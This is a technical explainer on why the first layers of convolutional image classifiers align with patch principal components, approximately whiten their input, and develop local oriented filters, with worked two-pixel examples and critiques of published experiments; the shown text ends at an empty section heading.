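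Both descriptions can be true, since the patch components may be the eigenvectors of both matrices. But only the patch components are available before training, because the gradients come from the trained network.

### From patch variance to filter variance

Alignment fixes the directions of the filter covariance but not the variances along them. If λᵢ is the variance of the patches along uᵢ, the missing information is a function that turns σᵢ = √λᵢ into τᵢ, the standard deviation of the filters along the same component:

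τᵢ = √(uᵢᵀC uᵢ).

These are the values in Chowers and Weiss's energy profile if the mean filter is zero. They are also defined for misaligned filters, so a smooth curve of τ against σ doesn't show that the filters are aligned.

Maennel and colleagues first measured the function on artificial data. They drew 30-dimensional Gaussian inputs with variances from 0.1 to 3.0, gave them random labels and trained a fully connected network 50 times. The curve rose and then fell. With a first layer of 2,048 units and ten inputs whose variances lay between 1 and 1.9, the curve only fell. With 256 units and 2,000 training examples in 30 dimensions, it only rose. In the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the curve rose and then fell for both real and random labels, but less smoothly.

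They suggest two reasons for this shape, without a formal argument. Components with more variance receive larger gradients, so the filters grow faster along them. But if the filters followed a component with very large variance too closely, it would dominate the layer's response. The average response variance of the layer is Σᵢ τᵢ²σᵢ², and for 5×5 CIFAR-10 patches the first component has a variance of 12.3 while the next has 1.45. If the filters varied equally in all directions, the first component would supply about 70% of the response variance from the top twelve. Training seems to counteract this by keeping the filters weaker along the first component.

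### Starting from the learned covariance

If the covariance contains most of what the first layer learns from training on random labels, new filters drawn from that covariance should be as useful as the trained ones. Maennel and colleagues tested this with a network that had 64 first-layer filters and a dense layer of 256 units. They trained it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 10,000 other images. Networks that kept the pre-trained filters learned the new images faster than networks starting from scratch.

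They then replaced the pre-trained filters with random samples from a Gaussian with the same covariance. Averaged over 12 runs, the advantage was the same within measurement error. They had rescaled all filters to their original norm, so larger weights can't explain the advantage. The faster start didn't require the specific shapes of the trained filters beyond their covariance.

Another experiment used no pre-training. The researchers set the 16 first-layer filters of a network with three convolutional layers to principal components of the patches and trained the network with real labels.

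| First-layer filters at the start | Training accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| Top 16 components, first one weakened | 34% | 61% | 55% |
| Top 16 components, equal strength | 29% | 59% | 55% |
| Components 4 to 19 | 17% | 56% | 53% |
| Bottom 16 components | 15% | 50% | 46% |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 37% | 70% | 51% |

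The top components helped only slightly, and at equal strength they were worse than random filters after 100 steps. Pre-training raised training accuracy much more but lowered test accuracy. (The gains were larger when the researchers treated the deeper layers in the same way.)

The bottom components may give poor results because filters along components of small variance produce small responses. This network has no batch normalisation to rescale them, so the layers above receive a weak signal. Rescaling all the filters to the same response variance would show whether the patterns of the bottom components are also less useful.

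Trockman and colleagues later sampled initial filters from learned covariances in ConvMixer and ConvNeXt, newer networks in which each spatial filter acts on a single channel. This gave higher accuracy than uniformly sampled weights, mainly for large filters and short training, but the early advantage faded quickly. A covariance from a narrower network often worked better than one from a network of the same size. Their formula for the covariance, built from Gaussian bumps without image data, usually did at least as well. A good starting covariance therefore doesn't have to come from the training images. Most of these filters act on earlier activations instead of pixels, so their success doesn't test alignment with patches.

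### Patch dictionaries in 2026

Martnishn's *Pre-Warm* (2026) compared several ways of setting first-layer filters from image patches in a small network with two convolutional layers. Half of the 32 first-layer filters kept their standard random weights. The other half were set to patterns from the first batch of training images, which were either raw patches, the patches' top principal components, or the averages of 16 k-means clusters of patches. Martnishn subtracted each patch's mean to remove overall brightness before computing the patterns. The values in each pattern were then scaled down towards its corners, so the principal components were no longer exact.

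The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after 5,000 steps of Adam and averaged over eight random seeds.

| Dataset | Accuracy with random filters | Raw patches | Principal components | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.44% | +0.21 | +0.98 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.08% | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.98% | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.69% | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
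| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.28% | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The gains for principal components on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.0003) and CIFAR-100 (p = 0.0016) and for k-means on SVHN (p = 0.0001) remain significant after a correction for the 15 comparisons in the table. The smaller gains for k-means on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.035) and MNIST (p = 0.009) do not.

The raw patches are a useful control because they went through the same weighting and rescaling. Image content in the filters was evidently not enough to produce the gain. But principal components are also perpendicular to one another, so 16 of them cover 16 different directions, while 16 random patches from photographs largely repeat the same few. Showing that the statistics of these particular images caused the gain would require a comparison with random perpendicular filters or the components of unrelated images.

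The method's rule for how many patches to sample was also fitted to the same five datasets, and the networks were far from fully trained. In ResNet-20, a deeper network, all three dictionaries did worse than random filters on CIFAR-10. Martnishn suggests that batch normalisation cancels the effect and that the first layer is a smaller part of the model. The small network also has batch normalisation after its first layer, so the first layer's smaller share of ResNet-20 is the more likely reason.

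## Whitening: how strongly the layer responds to each component

An aligned layer can still respond much more strongly to some components of the patches than to others. Neuroscientists have been interested for decades in a pattern of sensitivities called whitening, in which strong and weak components contribute equally to the layer's responses. This happens when the layer's sensitivity to each component is proportional to 1/L, where L is the standard deviation of the patches along that component, or the square root of the variance λ. The name comes from white noise, which has equal power at every frequency.

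### Equal variance in every direction

A set of filters, written as the rows of a square matrix W, whitens the patches if

W S Wᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. Each response then has variance 1, and no two responses are correlated.

One way to whiten the two grey pixels with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 is to divide the sum and difference filters by their standard deviations, √1.9 and √0.1, which gives (0.51, 0.51) and (2.24, −2.24). The filters (1.94, −1.22) and (−1.22, 1.94), each of which compares one pixel with its neighbour, whiten the pixels just as well. Rotating uncorrelated responses of equal variance keeps them uncorrelated and their variances equal, so infinitely many sets of filters whiten the pixels. Torralba and Weiss find that contrastive training, for which their theory predicts partial whitening, leaves the same choice of rotation open.

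All the solutions have the same matrix WᵀW, which equals S⁻¹. This matrix determines the distance between the responses to two patches:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ WᵀW (x₁ − x₂).

For example, two patches that differ by (1, 1) are 1.41 apart in pixel values, and so are two that differ by (1, −1). After whitening, the distances are 1.03 and 4.47. Whitening gives a change in overall brightness less weight than a change in the difference between the pixels because brightness changes are more common in these images.

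### Why a visual system might whiten

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent natural signals with as little redundancy as possible, because neurons and their electrical impulses use a lot of energy. This idea is known as the efficient coding hypothesis. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, so sending each one separately wastes capacity.

Suppose we send the two grey pixels through two channels, each of which adds independent noise with variance 0.1. For Gaussian signals, a channel carries ½ log₂(1 + v/0.1) bits, where v is the variance of its signal. If the channels carry the sum and the difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the total is 2.16 + 0.50 = 2.66 bits. Sending the raw pixels gives the same total. If we rescale the sum and the difference to variance 1 each, the total variance is still 2, but the channels carry 3.46 bits.

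This advantage depends on where the noise enters. Noise that is already in the pixels passes through the filter too, and whitening amplifies it most along the weakest components. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich therefore combined whitening with noise suppression in their theory of the retina, around 1990. In a simple version, the sensitivity to a component is proportional to

L/(L² + n),

where n is the variance of the pixel noise. For strong components this is close to 1/L, which is whitening. For components weaker than the noise it is close to L/n, so the sensitivity falls as the signal gets weaker. In photographs, where power falls with frequency, such a filter is most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

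Yang Dan, Atick and Clay Reid tested the idea in 1996 by showing cats films of natural scenes and recording from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. They found that the signals they recorded were decorrelated.

Later stages of vision may need a different code. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) draws on a proposal that these stages should devote more resources to the features that vary most, because they have to estimate complex features from few samples. The paper's 11-layer network detects edges with fixed wavelet filters and learns only the top principal components of each layer's filtered input. These components have equal norm, so they preserve the unequal variances instead of whitening them. After the network was trained on 10,000 unlabelled images, people recognised its last-layer features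 with 87% accuracy, compared with 68% for an untrained network. Because the spatial filters were fixed, this result is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary trained first layer whitens pixels.

### The energy profile

To compare a real layer with these theories, one needs its sensitivity to each component. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *Why do CNNs Learn Consistent Representations in their First Layer*, introduced the energy profile for this purpose. (This is an early version of their paper on the first layer, which appeared in 2023 with a different theory.) For K filters w₁ to w_K and the patch component uᵢ, the profile is

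eᵢ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²].

A layer can be perfectly aligned and still be far from whitening. For example, the four filters (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) from the discussion of alignment have a profile of 2.83 for the sum of the pixels and 1.41 for the difference. The layer is therefore twice as sensitive to the sum as to the difference, whereas whitening requires it to be only √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, times as sensitive.

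The energy profile gives only the diagonal of WᵀW in the basis of the patch components. If the filters' projections on different components are correlated, the profile can be proportional to 1/L even though WᵀW is not proportional to S⁻¹. Showing that a layer whitens therefore requires both a profile proportional to 1/L and projections that are uncorrelated across components.

### Similar profiles in different networks

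Chowers and Weiss trained an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 6,000 photographs of ten celebrities' faces, then measured the correlation between energy profiles. All comparisons below are between VGG networks, except the one with ResNet.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
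| VGG and ResNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and initial weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The profiles differed between image collections, whose patch statistics also differ, but hardly depended on the labels. Chowers and Weiss also calculated how far apart the first layers of an 11-layer and a 16-layer VGG placed many pairs of patches. The two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.97.

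The last row of the table is a poor measure of how much the profile has changed. Random initial filters are equally sensitive to all components on average, so their profile is flat apart from sampling noise of about 9% per component for 64 filters. The correlation between this noise and a trained profile will be near zero regardless of how much the profile has changed.

A high correlation can also come partly from the number of components. Networks trained on ImageNet with 7×7 filters, which have 147 components, had more similar profiles than networks trained on CIFAR, which have 27 components. When Chowers and Weiss compared only 27 of the 147 components, the correlations dropped to about the level found on CIFAR. Most of the extra similarity came from the broad shape of the profile, which all the networks share.

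### How gradient descent leads to whitening

In any convolutional network, the gradient for a first-layer filter is a weighted sum of the training patches. A filter that starts near zero therefore stays a weighted sum of patches throughout gradient descent, whatever the labels and later layers are. For example, if all the training photographs are grey, no patch contains a colour difference, so the filters can't learn to respond to one.

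To find out how sensitive the filters become to each component, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer without a ReLU, averages each filter's responses over all positions, and adds these averages to predict a label y. Assume that the patches have mean zero and that y is +1 or −1 equally often. Since the network is linear, the prediction is v·p̄, where v is the sum of the filters and p̄ is the average patch of the image.

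For a squared error of ½(y − v·p̄)², gradient descent adds a multiple of (y − v·p̄)p̄, averaged over the images, to every filter. Assume also that the patches within an image are uncorrelated with one another. The average patch then has the same principal components as single patches, and its variances are smaller by the same factor for all of them. Putting such common factors into the learning rate h, each step changes v along a component as follows:

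vᵢ ← vᵢ + h(qᵢ − Lᵢ²vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the projection of v on uᵢ, and qᵢ measures the correlation between the label and the average patch along uᵢ. The change is zero when vᵢ = qᵢ/Lᵢ², which is therefore the final value. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − hLᵢ². Starting from zero, after t steps

vᵢ = (qᵢ/Lᵢ²) [1 − (1 − hLᵢ²)ᵗ].

This leaves the size of qᵢ. If the labels have nothing to do with component i, qᵢ would be zero for an infinite set of images. In a finite set, some correlation remains by chance. Doubling the standard deviation of the patches along uᵢ doubles this chance correlation as well, so the typical size of qᵢ is proportional to Lᵢ. The sensitivity is then

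eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − hLᵢ²)ᵗ]/Lᵢ.

The theorem by Chowers and Weiss has an additional factor of 1/h², which is the same for every component and so doesn't affect the profile's shape. It also includes a term for the initial weights, which disappears as those weights get smaller.

Real labels give the same result as random ones if they are uncorrelated with each component. Chowers and Weiss found that the CIFAR-10 labels nearly meet this condition. Labels such as "day" and "night" would be strongly correlated with brightness, so the network would become more sensitive to that component than the formula predicts.

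### From the first step to the limit

For the two grey pixels, L² is 1.9 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference. With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 0.81 for the sum and by 0.99 for the difference.

| Steps | Sensitivity to the sum | Sensitivity to the difference | Ratio of sensitivities | Ratio of response standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 4.4 | 19 |
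| 10 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Limit | 0.73 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 1 |

In the pixels, the standard deviation of the sum is 4.4 times that of the difference. Training first increases this imbalance, because the filters grow fastest along the strong component. The layer reaches 88% of its final sensitivity to the sum after ten steps, but takes about 210 steps to reach the same percentage for the difference. It is equally sensitive to both after about 26 steps, and more sensitive to the difference from then on. In the limit, the responses are whitened, meaning that both components contribute equally to them.

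At any point in training, the sensitivity rises with L among the weakest components, which the network has barely started to learn, and falls as 1/L among the strongest, which it has finished learning. It peaks where L² is about 1.26/(ht), if h is small. For photographs with a 1/k² spectrum, the peak frequency is proportional to √t, so training four times as long doubles it.

This explains how a network can come to respond most strongly to intermediate frequencies, as VGG does on CIFAR-10. It also fits the curves Maennel and colleagues measured, some of which rose, some fell, and some rose and then fell. An experiment with a narrow range of variances may show only one side of the peak.

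The curve is similar to L/(L² + n), the noise-suppressing version of whitening, with 1/(ht) in place of the noise variance n. Low sensitivity to high frequencies can therefore result from stopping training early, so it doesn't show that the network has adapted to noise in the images.

### Fits to trained networks

The theory in the 2022 version fitted real networks poorly. It used labels of 0 and 1 and included the mean patch, which strongly influenced the predicted profile. Even with the best-fitting learning rate and number of steps, its correlation with the profiles of trained VGG and ResNet networks was only 0.42 to 0.57. The formula derived above, from the 2023 version, reached 0.90 to 0.96. Chowers and Weiss conclude that the first layers of these networks perform approximate whitening.

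However, the predicted curve for each network uses whichever number of steps t gives the best fit. Changing t can make the curve nearly proportional to L, nearly proportional to 1/L, or peaked anywhere in between. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if the curve had been predicted in advance. The real number of steps can't replace t, because h in the formula also contains factors such as the number of positions in the image. But the theory does predict that the best-fitting t should double if training continues at the same learning rate for twice as many steps. Another test would be to fit t on one network and use it to predict the curve for another network with the same training schedule.

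Correlation is also a lenient measure of fit because it ignores any constant added to the profile. For example, whitening three components with L = 1, 2 and 4 requires sensitivities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Sensitivities of 6, 5.5 and 5.25 correlate perfectly with these, but they produce response standard deviations of 6, 11 and 21, which are nearly as unequal as those of the pixels. A direct test would plot eᵢLᵢ, which should be the same for every component if the layer whitens its input.

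The energy profile is also calculated from the raw weights, so it ignores how batch normalisation rescales the responses in ResNet. For example, a layer of the sum and difference filters with equal norm has a flat profile, yet its outputs are exactly white after batch normalisation. For networks with batch normalisation, it would be better to calculate the profile from the rescaled filters γw/√(wᵀSw).

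Most image classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability given to the correct class, rather than squared error. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG with each loss and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the profiles. The correlation between the two losses' profiles was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on faces, but only 0.67 on CIFAR-100, so the effect of the loss isn't always negligible.

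### Activations ten pixels apart

Whitening should also reduce the correlation between responses at different positions. Colour values ten pixels apart in the images had a correlation above 0.5. Chowers and Weiss found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the activations of trained first layers at the same distance.

A 3×3 filter never covers two pixels that are ten apart, so whitening each patch doesn't guarantee this result, but a simple model shows why it happens. Suppose the correlation between pixels in a row is 0.94 for neighbours, 0.94² for pixels two apart, and so on, which gives 0.54 for pixels ten apart. The sum of two neighbouring pixels then has a correlation of 0.56 with the same sum ten pixels away, while the correlation for their difference is −0.02. Most of the variance of the raw pixels is in the sum, so their correlation is close to that of the sum. In a whitened layer,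 the sum and the difference have equal variance, so their correlations count equally and average 0.27.

Whitening predicts this decrease, but many other layers would show it too. In this model, any layer made up mostly of difference filters has a low correlation at ten pixels, even if its sensitivities are far from 1/L. Here too, random filters whose weights sum to zero would be a fairer control than an untrained layer.

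### Rescaling one component

To show that the patch statistics cause the profile, an experimenter has to change the statistics, because correlations alone can't establish cause. Chowers and Weiss tested their theory by rescaling the patches along a single principal component. They also adjusted the first layer's stride, the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. The stride matters because, when patches overlap, rescaling a component in one patch also changes the pixels it shares with others.

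The formula predicts that doubling L should halve the sensitivity to a component that the network has finished learning, but nearly double the sensitivity to one it has barely started to learn. In the two-pixel example, doubling the standard deviation of the difference raises the sensitivity to it by 75% after 10 steps and lowers it by 22% after 100 steps. If filters simply grew along the directions in which the patches vary most, the sensitivity would go up in both cases.

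### Correlated patches in the linear model

The derivation assumed that the patches within an image are uncorrelated, which is false for photographs. The error can be large because the linear network averages its responses over the whole image. Along a row of pixels, the differences between neighbours add up to the last pixel minus the first, because the pixels in between cancel. The average response of an edge filter therefore depends only on the borders of the image.

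In a row of 32 pixels with the correlations from the previous example, the sum of two neighbouring pixels has 32 times the variance of their difference. Averaging over all positions raises this ratio to about 1,300 because the patches are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the ratio would stay at 32. The linear network would therefore learn the difference far more slowly than the formula predicts. In the limit, it would be 36 times as sensitive to the difference as to the sum, although whitening the patches requires a factor of only 5.7.

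The good fits to VGG and ResNet suggest that this cancellation matters less in these networks, possibly because they have several convolutional layers separated by pooling or strides, so the later layers can give different positions different weights. The ReLU also prevents positive and negative responses from cancelling, but this seems to matter less. Chowers and Weiss trained a version of VGG without ReLUs and with average pooling instead of max pooling, and its energy profile was very similar to the ordinary network's. However, they chose the linear version's initialisation and number of epochs to give the best match.

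Correlated patches still have some effect, as the patch-shuffling experiment by Maennel and colleagues suggests.

### Every filter learns the same thing

In the linear model, gradient descent changes all the filters by the same vector, so the differences between them, and therefore their covariance, never change. If the initial weights were very small, the filters end up almost identical. In the two-pixel example, they could all become (2.75, −1.72). This layer has exactly the energy profile that whitening requires, with a sensitivity of 0.73 to the sum and 3.16 to the difference. But all its filters give the same response, so the layer reduces two numbers to one and its outputs are perfectly correlated.

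Real first layers learn many different filters, and Maennel and colleagues found clear preferred directions in their covariance. The linear model can therefore predict how sensitive a layer becomes to each component, but it doesn't explain which components each filter responds to.

Because all the filters share one update, they share each component's single chance correlation qᵢ with the labels. The formula uses the typical size of qᵢ, but a Gaussian qᵢ has an 8% probability of being less than a tenth of that size. Two sets of random labels would therefore give the linear network noticeably different profiles. In real networks, however, the profiles hardly change with the labels, perhaps because different filters receive different updates and the chance variation averages out.

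### Low frequencies in the whole network

Other research finds that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to low frequencies, which appears to contradict whitening. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) attributes this sensitivity to the training images, whose power is concentrated at low and middle frequencies. Their theory predicts that a network becomes more sensitive to frequencies where images have more power, whereas a whitening layer becomes less sensitive to them.

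Both findings can be true because the energy profile describes only the first layer. Later layers pool activations over larger and larger regions, which can remove fine detail that the first layer amplified. Training time may also play a role, since the linear formula gives more weight to the strong components early on. Measuring the sensitivity after each layer of the same network, at several points in training, would show where the preference changes.

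### Layers with the same profile

The energy profile averages the squared projections of the filters, so it contains no information about phase or position. The sign flips described earlier therefore leave the profile unchanged, and so does replacing all the filters with rotated mixtures of one another. For example, the filters (0.51, 0.51) and (2.24, −2.24) have the same profile as (1.94, −1.22) and (−1.22, 1.94).

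With larger filters, a layer of waves that fill the whole patch can also have exactly the same profile as a layer of small, oriented edges at different positions. Patch covariance and whitening therefore can't explain why trained networks so often learn the edges.

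## Why filters become local and oriented

For stationary images, the principal components of the patches are waves that fill the whole patch. Many trained filters are instead small edges or bars that fade out before the patch's border. Neuroscientists had seen the same mismatch long before AlexNet. The principal components that Olshausen and Field (1996) calculated from 8×8 patches of natural scenes were not local, and they did not match the full range of simple cells, the neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars in one small region.

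Researchers have offered three explanations for local filters: photographs contain structure that the covariance doesn't capture, convolution itself favours such filters, or the training objective favours them. More than one could be true. To test each one, an experimenter has to change the images, the network or the objective while keeping the other two fixed.

### Measuring localisation

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, measured how local a filter is with the inverse participation ratio,

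IPR = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)².

It is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For a filter on a row of 100 pixels, typical values are:

| Filter | IPR |
|---|---|
| A single pixel | 1 |
| The difference between two pixels | 0.5 |
| A Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 3 pixels | 0.13 |
| Random Gaussian weights | about 0.03 |
| A wave across the whole row | 0.015 |

The ratio does not depend on where the large weights are. A filter that subtracts one pixel from another has a ratio of 0.5 whether the two pixels are neighbours or 50 pixels apart, so it helps to look at the filters as well.

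The covariance of the images does not explain a high ratio. If the images are Gaussian with mean zero, the sign flips described earlier can spread an edge filter over the whole patch without changing the distribution of its responses.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes each patch as a weighted sum of patterns dᵢ and looks for patterns that need only a few large weights aᵢ per patch. One common form minimises

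‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ |aᵢ|,

averaged over patches, with the norm of every pattern fixed at 1. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many patterns at once.

For the ring of four pixels, the second term distinguishes between codes that the covariance can't tell apart. Both the four single pixels and the four waves can reproduce any image on the ring exactly. For the image (1, 0, 0, 0), the absolute weights add up to 1 with the pixel code and 1.71 with the wave code. For the image (1, −1, 1, −1), they add up to 4 with the pixel code and 2 with the wave code. The better code therefore depends on whether the images mostly contain isolated events or extended waves.

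Photographs mostly contain isolated events, such as the outlines of objects. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect sparse responses from Gabor filters, since a region with only a few prominent oriented structures produces mostly small responses and a few large ones at edges.

Olshausen and Field applied the method to natural images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). The patterns it learned were local, oriented and limited to a band of frequencies. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 2004) describes them as similar to wavelets.

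### Independent components

In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* (1997), Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose responses are as independent of one another as possible.

Whitening removes the correlations between responses but leaves their rotation undetermined. If the patches are Gaussian, whitened responses are independent after any rotation, so ICA cannot single out one rotation. If they are not, some rotations bring the responses closer to independence than others, usually the ones that make the responses least Gaussian.

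A simple case connects this to localisation. Suppose the pixels are independent and have the same excess kurtosis κ, which is the kurtosis minus 3 and therefore zero for a Gaussian. The excess kurtosis of a filter's response is then

κ × IPR.

If each pixel is zero 90% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, κ is 7, so the response of a single-pixel filter has an excess kurtosis of 7. The response of a wave-shaped filter across 100 such pixels has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.1. Making the response as non-Gaussian as possible therefore makes the filter as local as possible. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the nearly independent elements are more like short edges than single pixels, so the same procedure finds edges.

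Sparse coding and ICA show that photographs contain enough information to produce edge filters. But these methods optimize directly for sparseness or independence, and an image classifier is not trained for either. The patterns of a sparse code can also look different from the filters that compute its weights, just as Sw can look different from w.

### Edges with the covariance held fixed

Ingrosso and Goldt tested whether non-Gaussian images also produce local filters in a network trained only to classify. They generated artificial images of 28×28 pixels by drawing smooth Gaussian noise z and passing every pixel through a saturating function,

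x = ψ(gz)/Z,

where Z keeps the variance at 1. If the gain g is small, the images remain almost Gaussian. If it is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, with sharp edges between light and dark regions. The network had to separate images whose correlations extended over about 3 pixels from images whose correlations extended over about 6.

The network had 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, so nothing in its architecture made the filters local. It classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of the units learned filters with large weights in one small region. The others learned patterns of a few high-frequency waves across the whole image.

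As a control, the researchers drew Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance within each class as the sharp-edged images. The network classified these almost as well but learned no local filters. All its units became mixtures of waves, and their IPR stayed close to zero throughout training. Since the network, the task and the covariance were the same, the difference in filters must come from higher-order statistics.

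The timing supports this conclusion. Early in training, the test error was the same for both kinds of images, and a theory that treats the responses as Gaussian predicted it accurately. The theory became inaccurate at about the time the filters became local. The excess kurtosis of the responses also fell below zero then, as the formula κ × IPR suggests it would when most pixels are close to one of two values.

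Ingrosso and Goldt then simplified the network to a single unit, whose weights change approximately as

dw/dt = (terms in Cw) + c ΔT(w, w, w).

Here C is the pixel covariance within a class, and ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, a table of how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their covariances imply. ΔT is zero for Gaussian images. When the researchers removed the second term, the filter never became local, no matter how sharp the edges in the images were. When they kept the term, the filter's width closely followed the width of the strongest pattern in ΔT.

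The result is less clear-cut for ordinary networks. When Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the second layer, the filters were local early on but later developed wave-like patterns. With ReLUs and a cross-entropy loss, local filters appeared alongside low- and high-frequency filters.

Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks also fail to learn local filters from real photographs without special regularisation. Too little data may be part of the reason. Fourth-order statistics take many samples to estimate, and one of their experiments used 40 million images of 20×20 pixels. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters is applied to 900 patches in each, or 45 million in total. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they amount to fewer independent samples, but convolution could still help filters become local by providing more data.

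### Heavy tails are not enough

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which higher-order statistics matter for a single ReLU unit on the same kind of task. Early in training, with pixels of variance 1, the weights change approximately in proportion to

A(ρ) − (S₀ + S₁)w,

where S₀ and S₁ are the pixel covariances of the two classes. The vector ρ contains the correlation of each pixel with the unit's response in the second class, and the function A acts on each pixel's correlation separately.

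For Gaussian pixels, A multiplies every correlation by 0.80. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, A turns a correlation of 0.2 into 0.16 and a correlation of 0.8 into 0.82, so a fourfold ratio becomes about fivefold. Those of these pixels that already match the response well therefore get a disproportionately large update, and the weights concentrate around them.

The filter becomes local when the pixel values have negative enough excess kurtosis, that is, lighter tails than a Gaussian. With positive excess kurtosis, A compresses the differences and the filter remains spread out. In simulations with 30 sets of starting weights, the IPR was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for positive. A network with ten hidden units behaved the same way, learning sharply local filters from pixels with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and slow waves from pixels with one of 3.28.

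ICA doesn't depend on the sign of the excess kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues ran it on artificial images whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, and it found local filters, although their theory predicts that a ReLU unit would not. The term "higher-order statistics" therefore covers at least two mechanisms, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

Lufkin and colleagues also proved that certain heavy-tailed images can't produce local filters in their model. In an elliptical distribution, surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids, and every filter's response has the same distribution apart from its scale. All filters are therefore equally sparse, so sparseness gives no reason to prefer a local one. Under a mild condition on the covariances, the single unit learns a sinusoidal filter. In one test, the filter differed from a sinusoid by only about 10% of its norm,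 even though the responses had infinite kurtosis.

The earlier mixture of smooth and busy patches is elliptical if both groups have the same correlations. Differences in contrast explain much of the heavy tails in filter responses, but by themselves they can't explain why filters become local, which requires structure such as edges.

It is uncertain whether photographs meet the condition on single pixels. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* reports slightly light tails for brightness and heavy tails for colour. The light tails would favour local brightness filters only weakly, and the heavy tails would work against local colour filters. Lufkin and colleagues used only artificial data and suggest natural images as a next step.

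Other constraints may produce local filters. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) trains filters on small shifts of natural images and attributes the filters' localisation to short-range correlations combined with a non-negativity constraint. The non-negativity constraint can determine which rotation a network learns, because rotating a set of non-negative numbers usually makes some of them negative.

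### Local and oriented are different properties

An edge filter is both local and oriented, and explaining one property doesn't necessarily explain the other. The covariance alone can produce oriented filters that are not local, because a wave in two dimensions already has an orientation. A round blob is local but has no orientation.

Lufkin and colleagues state that their model doesn't produce selectivity for orientation or phase. This is a serious gap, because the printed filters of AlexNet are mostly oriented. Sparse coding of photographs produces both properties, probably because real edges are long in one direction and narrow in the other. The artificial images have sharp boundaries, but these aren't consistently straight over the width of a filter. Training the same small networks on images made of straight edges would show whether the missing straightness explains the gap. Lufkin and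 colleagues point instead to earlier work linking orientation selectivity to noise in a population of neurons.

### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that local, oriented filters follow from the architecture, whatever the images. (A bandpass filter responds to a limited range of frequencies.) Their argument starts from the same property that makes waves the principal components of stationary images. Convolution with any filter h only rescales a wave:

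e^(iux) * h = H(u) e^(iux),

where H is the Fourier transform of h. Waves are therefore the eigenfunctions of convolution, and they offer a natural way to describe its input.

But waves extend for ever, and a network also needs information about where things are. Hadji and Wildes therefore multiply the wave by a window that is largest in the centre and falls off towards the sides. Convolving an image with this product measures how strong the wave's frequency is near each position. If the window is Gaussian, the product is a Gabor function.

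Finally, they argue that training drives a network to cover as much of its input as possible, and that windowed waves are the right way for a convolutional layer to do so. They conclude that such filters should appear in every convolutional layer, whatever the training data or learning algorithm.

Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution, but it does not follow that learned filters should be waves. The eigenfunctions are the same for every filter. On the ring of four pixels, convolution with an edge, a single pixel or random weights changes only the scale of the same four waves. The eigenfunctions describe which inputs keep their shape and place no restriction on the weights. Covering the input doesn't require waves either, since 27 single-pixel filters cover all 3×3×3 patches as completely as 27 windowed waves.

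Convolution explains why a first-layer filter is 11 pixels wide rather than 224, but not why its weights fade out within the patch. It forces the weights to be zero outside the patch and leaves them free inside it, so a wave that runs at full strength to the edge of an 11×11 patch also satisfies the constraint.

### Evidence from noise and from deeper layers

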